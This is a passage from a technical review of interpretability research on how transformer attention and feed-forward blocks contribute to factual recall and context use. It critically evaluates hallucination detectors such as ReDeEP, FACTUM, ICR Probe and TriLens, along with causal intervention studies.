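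The researchers then applied the unembedding to each value and checked whether its top token was the one that followed the key's strongest training example. The match rate was close to zero up to layer 10 and rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so some neurons clearly link a pattern to its usual continuation. But most failed this strict test, and in at least 68% of examples the block's top token differed from the top token of every value. A feed-forward block usually adds a blend of hundreds of values rather than retrieving a single one.

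In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, annotators connected 55% of the values' top tokens to a recognizable concept in the Wikipedia model, against 23% for random vectors. The figures for GPT-2 were 37% and 16%. The top tokens for one GPT-2 value included "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

The paper also distinguishes a value's static score for each token, which training fixes, from its dynamic coefficient, which depends on the input. This complicates the inference, because every feed-forward addition combines stored vectors with coefficients that depend partly on the prompt, and neither ‖m‖ nor step KL separates their contributions.

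*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the feed-forward block. That caution seems right, because the formula would also hold for a block that stored no facts.

### What kind of memory

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) tested the division of labour between attention and feed-forward blocks in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences of characters containing a special trigger. Half the time, the character after the trigger was a target that differed from sequence to sequence, so the model could learn it only from the context. Otherwise, it was a noise token that was the same in every sequence, so the model could memorize it.

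The full model predicted the noise token about half the time, in line with its training data. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward block, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The second attention block focused on earlier appearances of the target, not on the noise. The second feed-forward block therefore seems to have stored the noise.

Their analysis of a simpler model suggests why. At the first training step, a handful of examples gives the feed-forward weights a clear signal about the noise token. For the attention weights to learn it as reliably, the number of examples must grow with the size of the vocabulary.

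They found something similar in Pythia-1B with the prompt "Madrid is located in". They truncated some feed-forward weights, keeping only the strongest components of each matrix:

| Next token | Full model | Truncated feed-forward weights |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |

The model must have learned the answer "Spain" in training, since the word isn't in the prompt, so this result doesn't show context winning out over memory. Chen, Bruna and Bietti count factual recall as in-context reasoning because the model has to combine the subject with the relation. They associate feed-forward blocks with a simpler kind of memory that depends only on the last token, such as predicting "the" after "in". Their result supports a link between feed-forward blocks and common word sequences, but provides little evidence about facts. Weakening the feed-forward blocks made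 a stored fact more likely, although the fact may still have come from the feed-forward weights that remained.

The architecture also does not require this division, although training tends to produce it. In a model with no feed-forward blocks, attention's value matrix learned both the noise and the in-context task, and stored them in different directions.

Truncation also doesn't reliably improve the use of context. On GSM8K maths problems, it raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt included one worked example. With eight examples, Phi-3's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 56.0% to 53.8%.

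### A large feed-forward addition can be amplified context

The feed-forward block computes m from h + a, so it can process what attention has just added. Suppose h = (1, 0) and attention adds a = (0, 0.5) from another position. A feed-forward neuron then adds six times the second entry of its input back to that entry. Ignoring normalization, m = (0, 3), and feed-forward has a norm share of 86%. But m would be zero without a, so the block has only amplified information that attention brought from the context.

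Smithline and Mascioli's modular addition models behave in a similar way, since their feed-forward blocks work on numbers that only attention can bring.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how feed-forward blocks change the amount each token contributes to the vector at a position. After attention, that vector is a sum of contributions from several tokens. The feed-forward block then applies a non-linear function, whose output cannot easily be split into the same parts, so they used integrated gradients for that step. This method moves an input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the effect of each part along the way.

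The result is one map of token contributions before the feed-forward network and another after it. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two maps, which averaged 0.21 per layer in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Feed-forward networks therefore alter the ranking of tokens but mostly preserve it. They often strengthen links between parts of a phrase, such as "soap" and "opera" in BERT's first layer. The changes correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with how often the two words occur together.

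The surrounding components then undo much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward network has more than twice the norm of the network's output. The next normalization also tends to shrink the few entries where that output is largest. When the researchers ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest learned scales, the feed-forward change fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

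This limits how much the reweighting affects the rest of the network, but not how much it affects norm shares, because they use the length of m before the residual stream dilutes it.

The maps are also computed separately for each layer, so the contribution labeled "soap" is that of the vector at that word's position, which may already contain information from other words and from earlier feed-forward blocks.

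### Attention can deliver stored knowledge

Attention can also dominate a layer while adding information that was not in the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

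They first blocked attention from the last position to the subject, "Beats Music", over a window of several layers at a time. Doing this in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, so critical information was moving from the subject to the last position in those layers.

They applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token to find out what was moving. By the upper layers, close to half of its top 50 tokens were words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For the average of the subject's original token vectors, the rate was only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the models' layers had added most of these associations. The researchers then zeroed each type of block in turn and found that early feed-forward blocks were the main source.

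Attention in the upper layers then extracted the answer in about 70% of cases. The prompt supplied the name "Beats Music", but early feed-forward blocks had supplied much of the model's information about it, in different layers and at a different position. A researcher measuring dominance at the last position could miss that contribution, see a large addition from attention, and conclude that the answer came from the context.

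Attention heads also store knowledge in their parameters. Geva and colleagues found that the extracting heads often encode links between subjects and attributes there. A head that receives a vector for "Beats Music" and writes one for "Apple" is itself performing a lookup. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "subject heads", which attend to the subject and extract facts about it even when the prompt is about something else. What these heads write depends on the subject in the prompt, but the facts come from training.

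In theory, attention can select the right fact about a subject without any feed-forward block. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model that does this with one attention head per relation, but the construction doesn't show that training produces such a model.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared real models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They added noise to the subject's token vectors, which made the correct answer less likely, then restored the original output of one block at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring early feed-forward blocks recovered the most probability in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, while restoring early attention blocks recovered the most in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model.

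Two details complicate these results. The DeepSeek model is a further-trained version of Qwen, so it isn't an independent case. Also, when Choe and colleagues kept the early attention outputs in their noisy state, the recovery barely fell. They concluded that this test hadn't suppressed attention enough. They then zeroed each type of block over five consecutive layers instead, and again found a larger role for attention.

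Even if attention does play that role, it may not be storing the facts. Attention at the last token of a name gathers the earlier parts, so restoring its output also restores information about who or what the prompt is about. The experiment is decent evidence against assuming that every model family recalls facts the same way, but it doesn't show where Qwen stores them.

### How much attention takes from other positions

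Attention also reads its own position, so not even the part of a that comes from the prompt is all new context. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated a context-mixing ratio:

‖from other positions‖ / (‖from other positions‖ + ‖from the same position‖)

They computed it in several ways on 992 passages from Wikipedia:

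| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors attention moves | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, assuming the stream counts for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, including the stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, including the stream and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The drop from about 85% to 19% comes mostly from counting the existing stream as part of the same position's contribution. Within attention's own output, other positions still account for about 85% on average. A norm share leaves the stream out, so a token's attention to its own position is a fairly small problem for that measure in these models. It can be a large problem for individual tokens, since the lowest value in BERT-base was 4.9%.

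The 19% figure matters more for claims about a whole layer, because an attention block can add a vector made almost entirely of context and still leave the residual stream mostly unchanged. The share varied with model size, from 37% in BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large.

Context contributes more than 19% of BERT's final vector, because each layer's input already contains what earlier layers mixed in. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81% of its input and took 19% from other positions, only about 8% of the original token would remain after the last layer. This calculation is crude because vector lengths don't add up like percentages and Kobayashi and colleagues left out the feed-forward blocks. They also studied only masked language models, whose training includes reproducing some words left visible in the input. Training a model to predict the next token does less to encourage preserving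 the current one.

### Tracing an addition back to its source

Tracing each addition back to the tokens it depends on is one way to replace the inference with a measurement. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) does this within a single layer of BERT-base. It uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each token contributes to each attention head and how much each head contributes to the layer's output. Multiplying the two and summing over the heads gives each token's contribution, which the paper compares with a direct calculation for the whole layer.

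The agreement depended mainly on the baseline for attention. The best baseline started every token's vector as a copy of the vector at the position Suzuki and colleagues were explaining. That position's own vector then never changes, so its contribution is automatically zero. They have to estimate it separately, from another baseline or from the attention weights, which makes the method a poor check on self-reading. Their second step also includes the residual additions and normalizations, so it doesn't isolate m.

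UNPACK, the method in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), traces contributions through the whole network. It treats both attention and feed-forward blocks as lookups with keys and values. It starts with each block's direct contribution to the predicted token's logit and divides that contribution among the values the block used. It then passes each share back to the earlier additions that caused the block to select that value, and repeats this until all the shares reach the original token vectors.

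They tested the method on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". In GPT-2 Small, "Alice" received the most credit in 97 of 100 prompts. In Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, the correct name ranked first for credit in every prompt. The method also detected that the second "Bob" lost the credit it would normally receive, which matches earlier experimental findings on how GPT-2 Small solves this task.

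This is a useful test of tracing, but the answer was always in the prompt. UNPACK gives all its final credit to tokens and none to weights, and the contributions computed by Suzuki and colleagues' method also sum to one over the tokens. If a model recalls that the capital of France is Paris, these methods must credit words such as "France" and "capital", even though the link between them and "Paris" is in the weights. A trace can still help when a document in the prompt states the answer, because credit on the document's "Paris" would suggest copying, while credit on "France" in the question would suggest recall.

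Changing the prompt while keeping the weights fixed is a more direct test. Suppose a model answers "Apple" when asked who owns Beats Music, with no document in the prompt. We then add a document claiming that Sony owns it, and check whether the model switches to "Sony", following the document, or still answers "Apple" from memory. We would learn much less from a document that correctly names Apple, because the model could get that answer from either source.

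To test individual blocks, a researcher can record a and m with each version of the document, then swap one block's addition at a time between the two runs. If swapping an addition moves the answer from "Apple" towards "Sony", that addition carries information that depends on the document, whichever type of block produced it. False documents may make a model behave unusually, so the test is worth repeating with invented companies, about which the model has no memories.

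### Where the inference may still hold

Defenders of the inference can reply that it only needs to hold on average, for factual recall, and a good deal of evidence supports them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites a series of studies that located and edited facts in feed-forward blocks as strong evidence that the blocks store facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a review, also places factual recall mainly in feed-forward layers. It gives the example of a single weight that could link a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature. Geva and colleagues' 2023 experiments support this view for the early layers, as do Choe and colleagues' results for GPT and Llama models.

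I think this reply succeeds as a claim about storage: in many models, feed-forward blocks probably do supply most of the facts.

A stored fact may enter the stream at the subject's position in an early layer, while the researcher measures dominance at the last position in a late layer. A score that covers only the last position can miss the fact's contribution or count it as part of the output of the attention block that moved it there.

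An average tendency can also be too weak to classify a single answer. Suppose feed-forward dominates in 70% of answers from memory and 50% of answers from the prompt, and the two kinds of answer are equally common. When feed-forward dominates, the probability that the answer came from memory is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.25), or 58%. Hallucination detectors such as ReDeEP have to judge answers one at a time, so they need a gap much larger than these 20 percentage points, and it has to be measured on answers whose source is already known.

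## Using the measures to detect hallucination

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the text in its prompt. Many systems try to prevent hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. The model can still contradict the documents or add claims that they don't contain. If attention brings in information from the documents and feed-forward blocks supply stored facts, comparing the two blocks might reveal when this happens. Several research groups have built detectors based on that idea.

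A detector gives each answer a score, and researchers usually judge the detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so it can't show whether the explanation behind the score is right.

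### Measuring the feed-forward step

*ReDeEP* calculates a parametric knowledge score for each feed-forward block:

parametric knowledge score = JS(p1, p2)

Here p1 and p2 are the logit-lens readings just before and just after the block, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The method also calculates an external context score for each attention head. It finds the 10% of document tokens the head weights most, averages their last-layer vectors, and takes the cosine between this average and the current token's last-layer vector. Last-layer vectors include what every feed-forward block added, so this score doesn't isolate attention.

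The detector adds up the parametric scores of selected feed-forward blocks and subtracts a weighted sum of the context scores of selected heads. A high total is supposed to indicate a hallucination.

The researchers developed the scores on Llama 2 7B and RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries in which human annotators marked the hallucinations. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones, while late feed-forward blocks had higher parametric scores in the hallucinated responses. *ReDeEP* concludes that these blocks cause hallucinations by adding too much stored knowledge, while the model loses information that its attention heads had retrieved. *InterpDetect*, which presents a later detector, gives the same explanation.

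On RAGTruth, the version that scores individual tokens had these AUROCs:

| Model | Parametric score alone | Context score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

A second version, which compares longer passages, did better on the two Llama 2 models. On each model, the better of the two versions beat the strongest competing method by 0.016 to 0.043. The competing methods included classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors and systems that use another model to check each claim.

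The parametric score detects hallucinations on its own, but it adds only 0.009 to 0.019 to the context score in this table. The parametric score can also be the stronger of the two. On a second dataset, Dolly, the passage version for Llama 3 8B reached 0.733 with the parametric score alone, 0.617 with the context score alone and 0.735 with both.

The choice of blocks is also less specific than the explanation suggests. For Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth, the token version used 30 of the model's 32 feed-forward blocks rather than only a few late ones.

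To test whether five suspect feed-forward blocks cause hallucination, the researchers multiplied the blocks' outputs by ten and measured how much less likely truthful responses became. The drop was larger than for blocks in neighbouring layers. This shows that the model's responses are sensitive to these blocks, but the experiment used only truthful responses, so it doesn't show that the blocks caused the hallucinated ones. A block that normally adds a longer vector would also tend to have a larger effect when multiplied by ten, regardless of what it stores.

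In a second, more relevant intervention, the researchers multiplied the additions of selected attention heads by 5 and those of selected feed-forward blocks by 0.2 whenever the detector flagged a possible hallucination on RAGTruth. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o tended to rate the adjusted answers as more truthful. Because the researchers changed both types of block at once, the improvement could have come entirely from the change to attention.

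### Does the parametric score respond to context?

*LUMINA* (2025), another detector for retrieval-augmented generation, argues that earlier work of this kind showed that its scores correlate with hallucination but did not check whether they reflect the model's use of context and knowledge. One way to check is to change the context and see whether the scores change.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They asked the model about the family relations of public figures and gave it unrelated filler, biography without family details, evidence that implied the answer, or the answer itself as context. More useful context raised the context score and lowered the parametric score.

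The effect on the parametric score was weak. Cliff's delta, the probability that one group's value is higher minus the probability that it is lower, averaged −0.157 between neighbouring levels of usefulness. Assuming no ties, a response with more useful context had the lower parametric score about 58% of the time. The context score moved in the expected direction about 81% of the time.

In another test, the model identified a species' genus as it received more of the species' classification. The parametric score fell as the model received new information and levelled off when later steps only repeated earlier information. In a question-answering system with web access, removing the search results before the final step raised the score by 0.214 on average.

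These results are useful because they show that the score responds to information and not just to the length of a chain of steps. But Chen and colleagues chose the family questions because the model was unlikely to have memorized the answers, so the fall in the parametric score on those questions probably doesn't mean that the model recalled the answers less.

Useful context may instead make the prediction nearly certain before the feed-forward block runs, which also lowers the divergence. Comparing only positions where p1 is equally certain would help test this explanation. The researchers call the score a heuristic proxy for dependence on stored knowledge, which is all their evidence supports.

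### Measuring length instead

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, reject the logit lens as an unreliable guide to the state of the stream. They replace the parametric knowledge score with ‖m‖, the length of the feed-forward addition, which they call parametric force. Their detector combines it with three other scores:

- the cosine between a and m, which shows whether the two additions point the same way;
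- the share of attention that each head gives to the first token;
- a context score similar to the one in *ReDeEP*, but using all the document tokens, weighted by attention.

Dassen and colleagues tested the detector on citations. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote reports from up to 15 documents, with a numbered source after each statement. The detector examined the digit in each citation and predicted whether that source supported the statement. A larger Llama model supplied the labels, which agreed reasonably well with human judgments in a sample of 100. The 8B model produced 465 correct citations and 107 hallucinated ones.

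| Scores used, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|
| *ReDeEP* scores, re-implemented | 0.536 | 0.613 |
| Context score and ‖m‖ | 0.677 | 0.687 |
| All four scores | 0.737 | 0.736 |

The older scores do much better with the second classifier, so the gain depends a lot on which classifier is used. They still do worse than perplexity, which reached 0.670 without a trained classifier. A person would need to check even the best detector's results, since only about a third of the citations it flagged were hallucinated.

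Dassen and colleagues found higher parametric force for correct citations in both models, so they associate correct citation with larger feed-forward contributions. *ReDeEP* associates hallucination with feed-forward blocks that contribute too much. Both correlations can be real, because *ReDeEP* averages a change in prediction over a whole response, while Dassen and colleagues measure a length at a single digit. But the two results can't both support a general rule about what a large feed-forward contribution means.

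Dassen and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward blocks confirm the documents' claims from memory. That is possible for the claims, but the model can't have learned in training which number each document would have in this prompt, so the information needed to choose the digit must come from the context. A longer m at that position might therefore mean that the block is amplifying information that attention brought in from the context. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares correct and hallucinated citations without changing either block.

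The cosine between a and m is even harder to interpret. In the 3B model, correct citations had a higher cosine. In the 8B model, they had a lower cosine under logistic regression but a higher one under the other two classifiers. Dassen and colleagues interpret the logistic regression result as evidence that the blocks of larger models specialize in different information. But this evidence is weak, because the direction of the difference probably varies with how the method summarizes the layers for different classifiers.

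### Comparing the update with attention scores

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, consider and reject the ratio a/(a + m), which divides attention's addition, a, by the layer's total change. The feed-forward block's addition, m, depends on a, so the ratio can't show whether that block added new stored knowledge or reinforced what attention supplied.

Their alternative, the ICR score (for "information contribution to residual stream"), compares two distributions over the tokens in the text:

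- the attention distribution, which averages the heads' attention scores and applies softmax;
- the update distribution, which projects a + m onto each token's vector and applies softmax to the results.

The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two distributions, computed over only the 20 tokens with the most attention. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, because the stream moved towards the tokens that received the most attention. They interpret a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block drove it.

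In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were low in layers 0–3, rose from layer 4 to a peak around layers 10–15, and fell again after layer 21. The pattern was nearly the same on four datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention dominates the early layers, feed-forward blocks dominate the middle, and attention dominates again near the end. In Qwen2-VL-2B, however, Shanbhag and colleagues measured a feed-forward norm share that rose steeply in late layers.

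A mismatch with the attention scores does not by itself show that the feed-forward block dominates, because attention's value and output matrices can also change the direction of the vectors it moves. Suppose the feed-forward block adds nothing, two earlier tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and attention reads only from the first. If attention's matrices turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), then a = (0, 1), which is the second token's vector.

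The update's projections onto the two tokens are 0 and 1, which softmax converts to 0.27 and 0.73. The attention distribution is (1, 0). The ICR score is 0.37 nats, more than half the maximum of 0.69, so this layer would count as feed-forward-driven even though m is zero.

The opposite error is also possible. If attention adds nothing and the feed-forward block adds (5, 0), the update distribution is (0.993, 0.007) and the score is about 0.002. The layer would count as attention-driven, although the feed-forward block made the whole change.

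The score also depends on the length of the update. With projections of 2, 1 and 0, the update distribution is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). If the attention distribution is the same, the score is zero. Doubling both a and m raises the score to 0.03, although it changes neither the direction nor the balance between the blocks. Part of the pattern across layers could therefore come from updates getting longer or shorter.

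The score detects hallucination fairly well. On HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, the best single layer in Qwen2.5 was layer 11, with an AUROC of 0.769. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small neural network, the ICR Probe, on the scores from all layers. Across three models and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.844, and it beat the other methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. The probe sometimes transferred less well to new kinds of question. When trained on Llama 3's answers to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, it reached only 0.566 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

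One of their experiments tests how much the detector relies on the comparison that is supposed to identify the dominant block. They replaced the attention distribution with a uniform one, so the score no longer used attention and measured only how evenly the update's projections spread over the tokens. On HaluEval with Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.799. Since guessing gives 0.5, the altered detector kept 87% of the original's advantage over guessing. Most of the detection therefore doesn't need the comparison.

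### Reading the entropy of each addition

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, use the logit lens but don't compare one reading with another. For each layer, they apply the lens separately to the updated stream, h + a + m, to a alone and to m alone. They then calculate the entropy of each reading:

H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. A model with 28 layers gives 84 entropies, which a small neural network uses to classify the answer.

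These numbers can't show which block dominates, because an isolated reading doesn't depend on the length of the addition. Yang and colleagues describe the readings only as the preferences of an isolated addition, and the entropies only as a correlate of hallucination.

They tested the method on three models and four question-answering datasets, with about 10,000 examples from each. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the AUROCs were:

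| Entropies used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stream only | 0.868 |
| Stream and attention | 0.897 |
| Stream and feed-forward | 0.893 |
| All three | 0.909 |

Most of the performance comes from the stream's entropy, which doesn't distinguish between the blocks. Attention and feed-forward then improve performance by similar amounts. Adding the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the readings from a and m, which directly measures their disagreement, raised the average by only 0.001.

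Yang and colleagues also compared isolated readings with a reading of the stream between the blocks, h + a, and the isolated readings improved error detection more. A simple linear classifier using only the stream's entropy averaged 0.814. Adding the entropy of h + a raised the average to 0.833, while adding the isolated entropies of a and m raised it to 0.878.

The reported advantage over the ICR Probe, 0.121 on average, needs an independent check. Yang and colleagues say they ran every competing method themselves, but all four of their ICR Probe results for Gemma 2 match those of Zhang and colleagues to four decimal places, including one for which the two papers used different versions of SQuAD. Also, the same three entropies and type of classifier average 0.909 in Yang and colleagues' main results but 0.869 in a later table.

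The task may also be easier than catching a model's own mistakes. For HaluEval and SQuAD2, Yang and colleagues used the labels that come with the datasets, so the model was processing answers it hadn't written. An answer the model would be unlikely to generate might raise the entropy simply because it is unexpected.

### Why a score can predict errors without explaining them

Suppose half of all questions are about obscure people and half are about famous people. The model gets 60% of the questions about obscure people wrong, and 80% of its answers to them have a high feed-forward score. For famous people, it gets 10% wrong, and 20% of its answers have a high score. Within each group, the score is unrelated to whether the answer is wrong.

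Overall, 50% of the high-scoring answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones, so the score is a useful warning. But reducing the feed-forward additions wouldn't correct any errors, because obscurity causes both the high scores and the mistakes.

To test whether a signal causes hallucination or only predicts it, researchers can change the signal and check whether the answer changes. Recent studies have done this for other internal signals of hallucination, with mixed results.

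*Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect hallucinations from a model's internal vectors, then pushed the vectors along the directions the classifiers used. This corrected 0% of the hallucinations, in models of different designs and sizes. The paper concludes that the directions correlate with hallucination but are not the mechanism behind it.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found a similar result for individual neurons that detect hallucinations in medical answers. Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Neurons that were better at detecting hallucinations didn't have larger effects on the answers.

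A signal can also be causal without being the only source of the behaviour. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that suppressing a selected group of feed-forward neurons changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons did. But the selection method picked representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question-answering datasets. The evidence supports a causal role for the group, but not the claim that hallucination is located in those particular neurons.

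*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a more successful intervention in layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B. The hallucination direction was the difference between the average vectors for hallucinated and correct answers. Moving the vectors further along this direction or away from it shifted the model's answers in opposite ways, and stronger changes had larger effects. Using a trained classifier's weights as the direction had a weaker and inconsistent effect. The experiment covered one model and one dataset, but it shows that two directions that both detect hallucinations can differ in their effects.

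None of these four studies tested the parametric score, ‖m‖, the ICR score or the entropies. A comparable test of *ReDeEP* would start with hallucinated answers and scale down only the feed-forward blocks with high parametric scores. A control run would scale down other feed-forward blocks whose additions are equally long. If the explanation is right, scaling down the high-scoring blocks should make more answers agree with the document than the control does.

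Even a positive result wouldn't show that the blocks had added stored knowledge, because they might have been amplifying a misleading part of the prompt. Swapping m between runs with different documents would test for that. Neither test is needed just to flag doubtful answers for review, provided the score keeps working on new data, but anyone planning to weaken feed-forward blocks to prevent hallucinations needs at least the first test.
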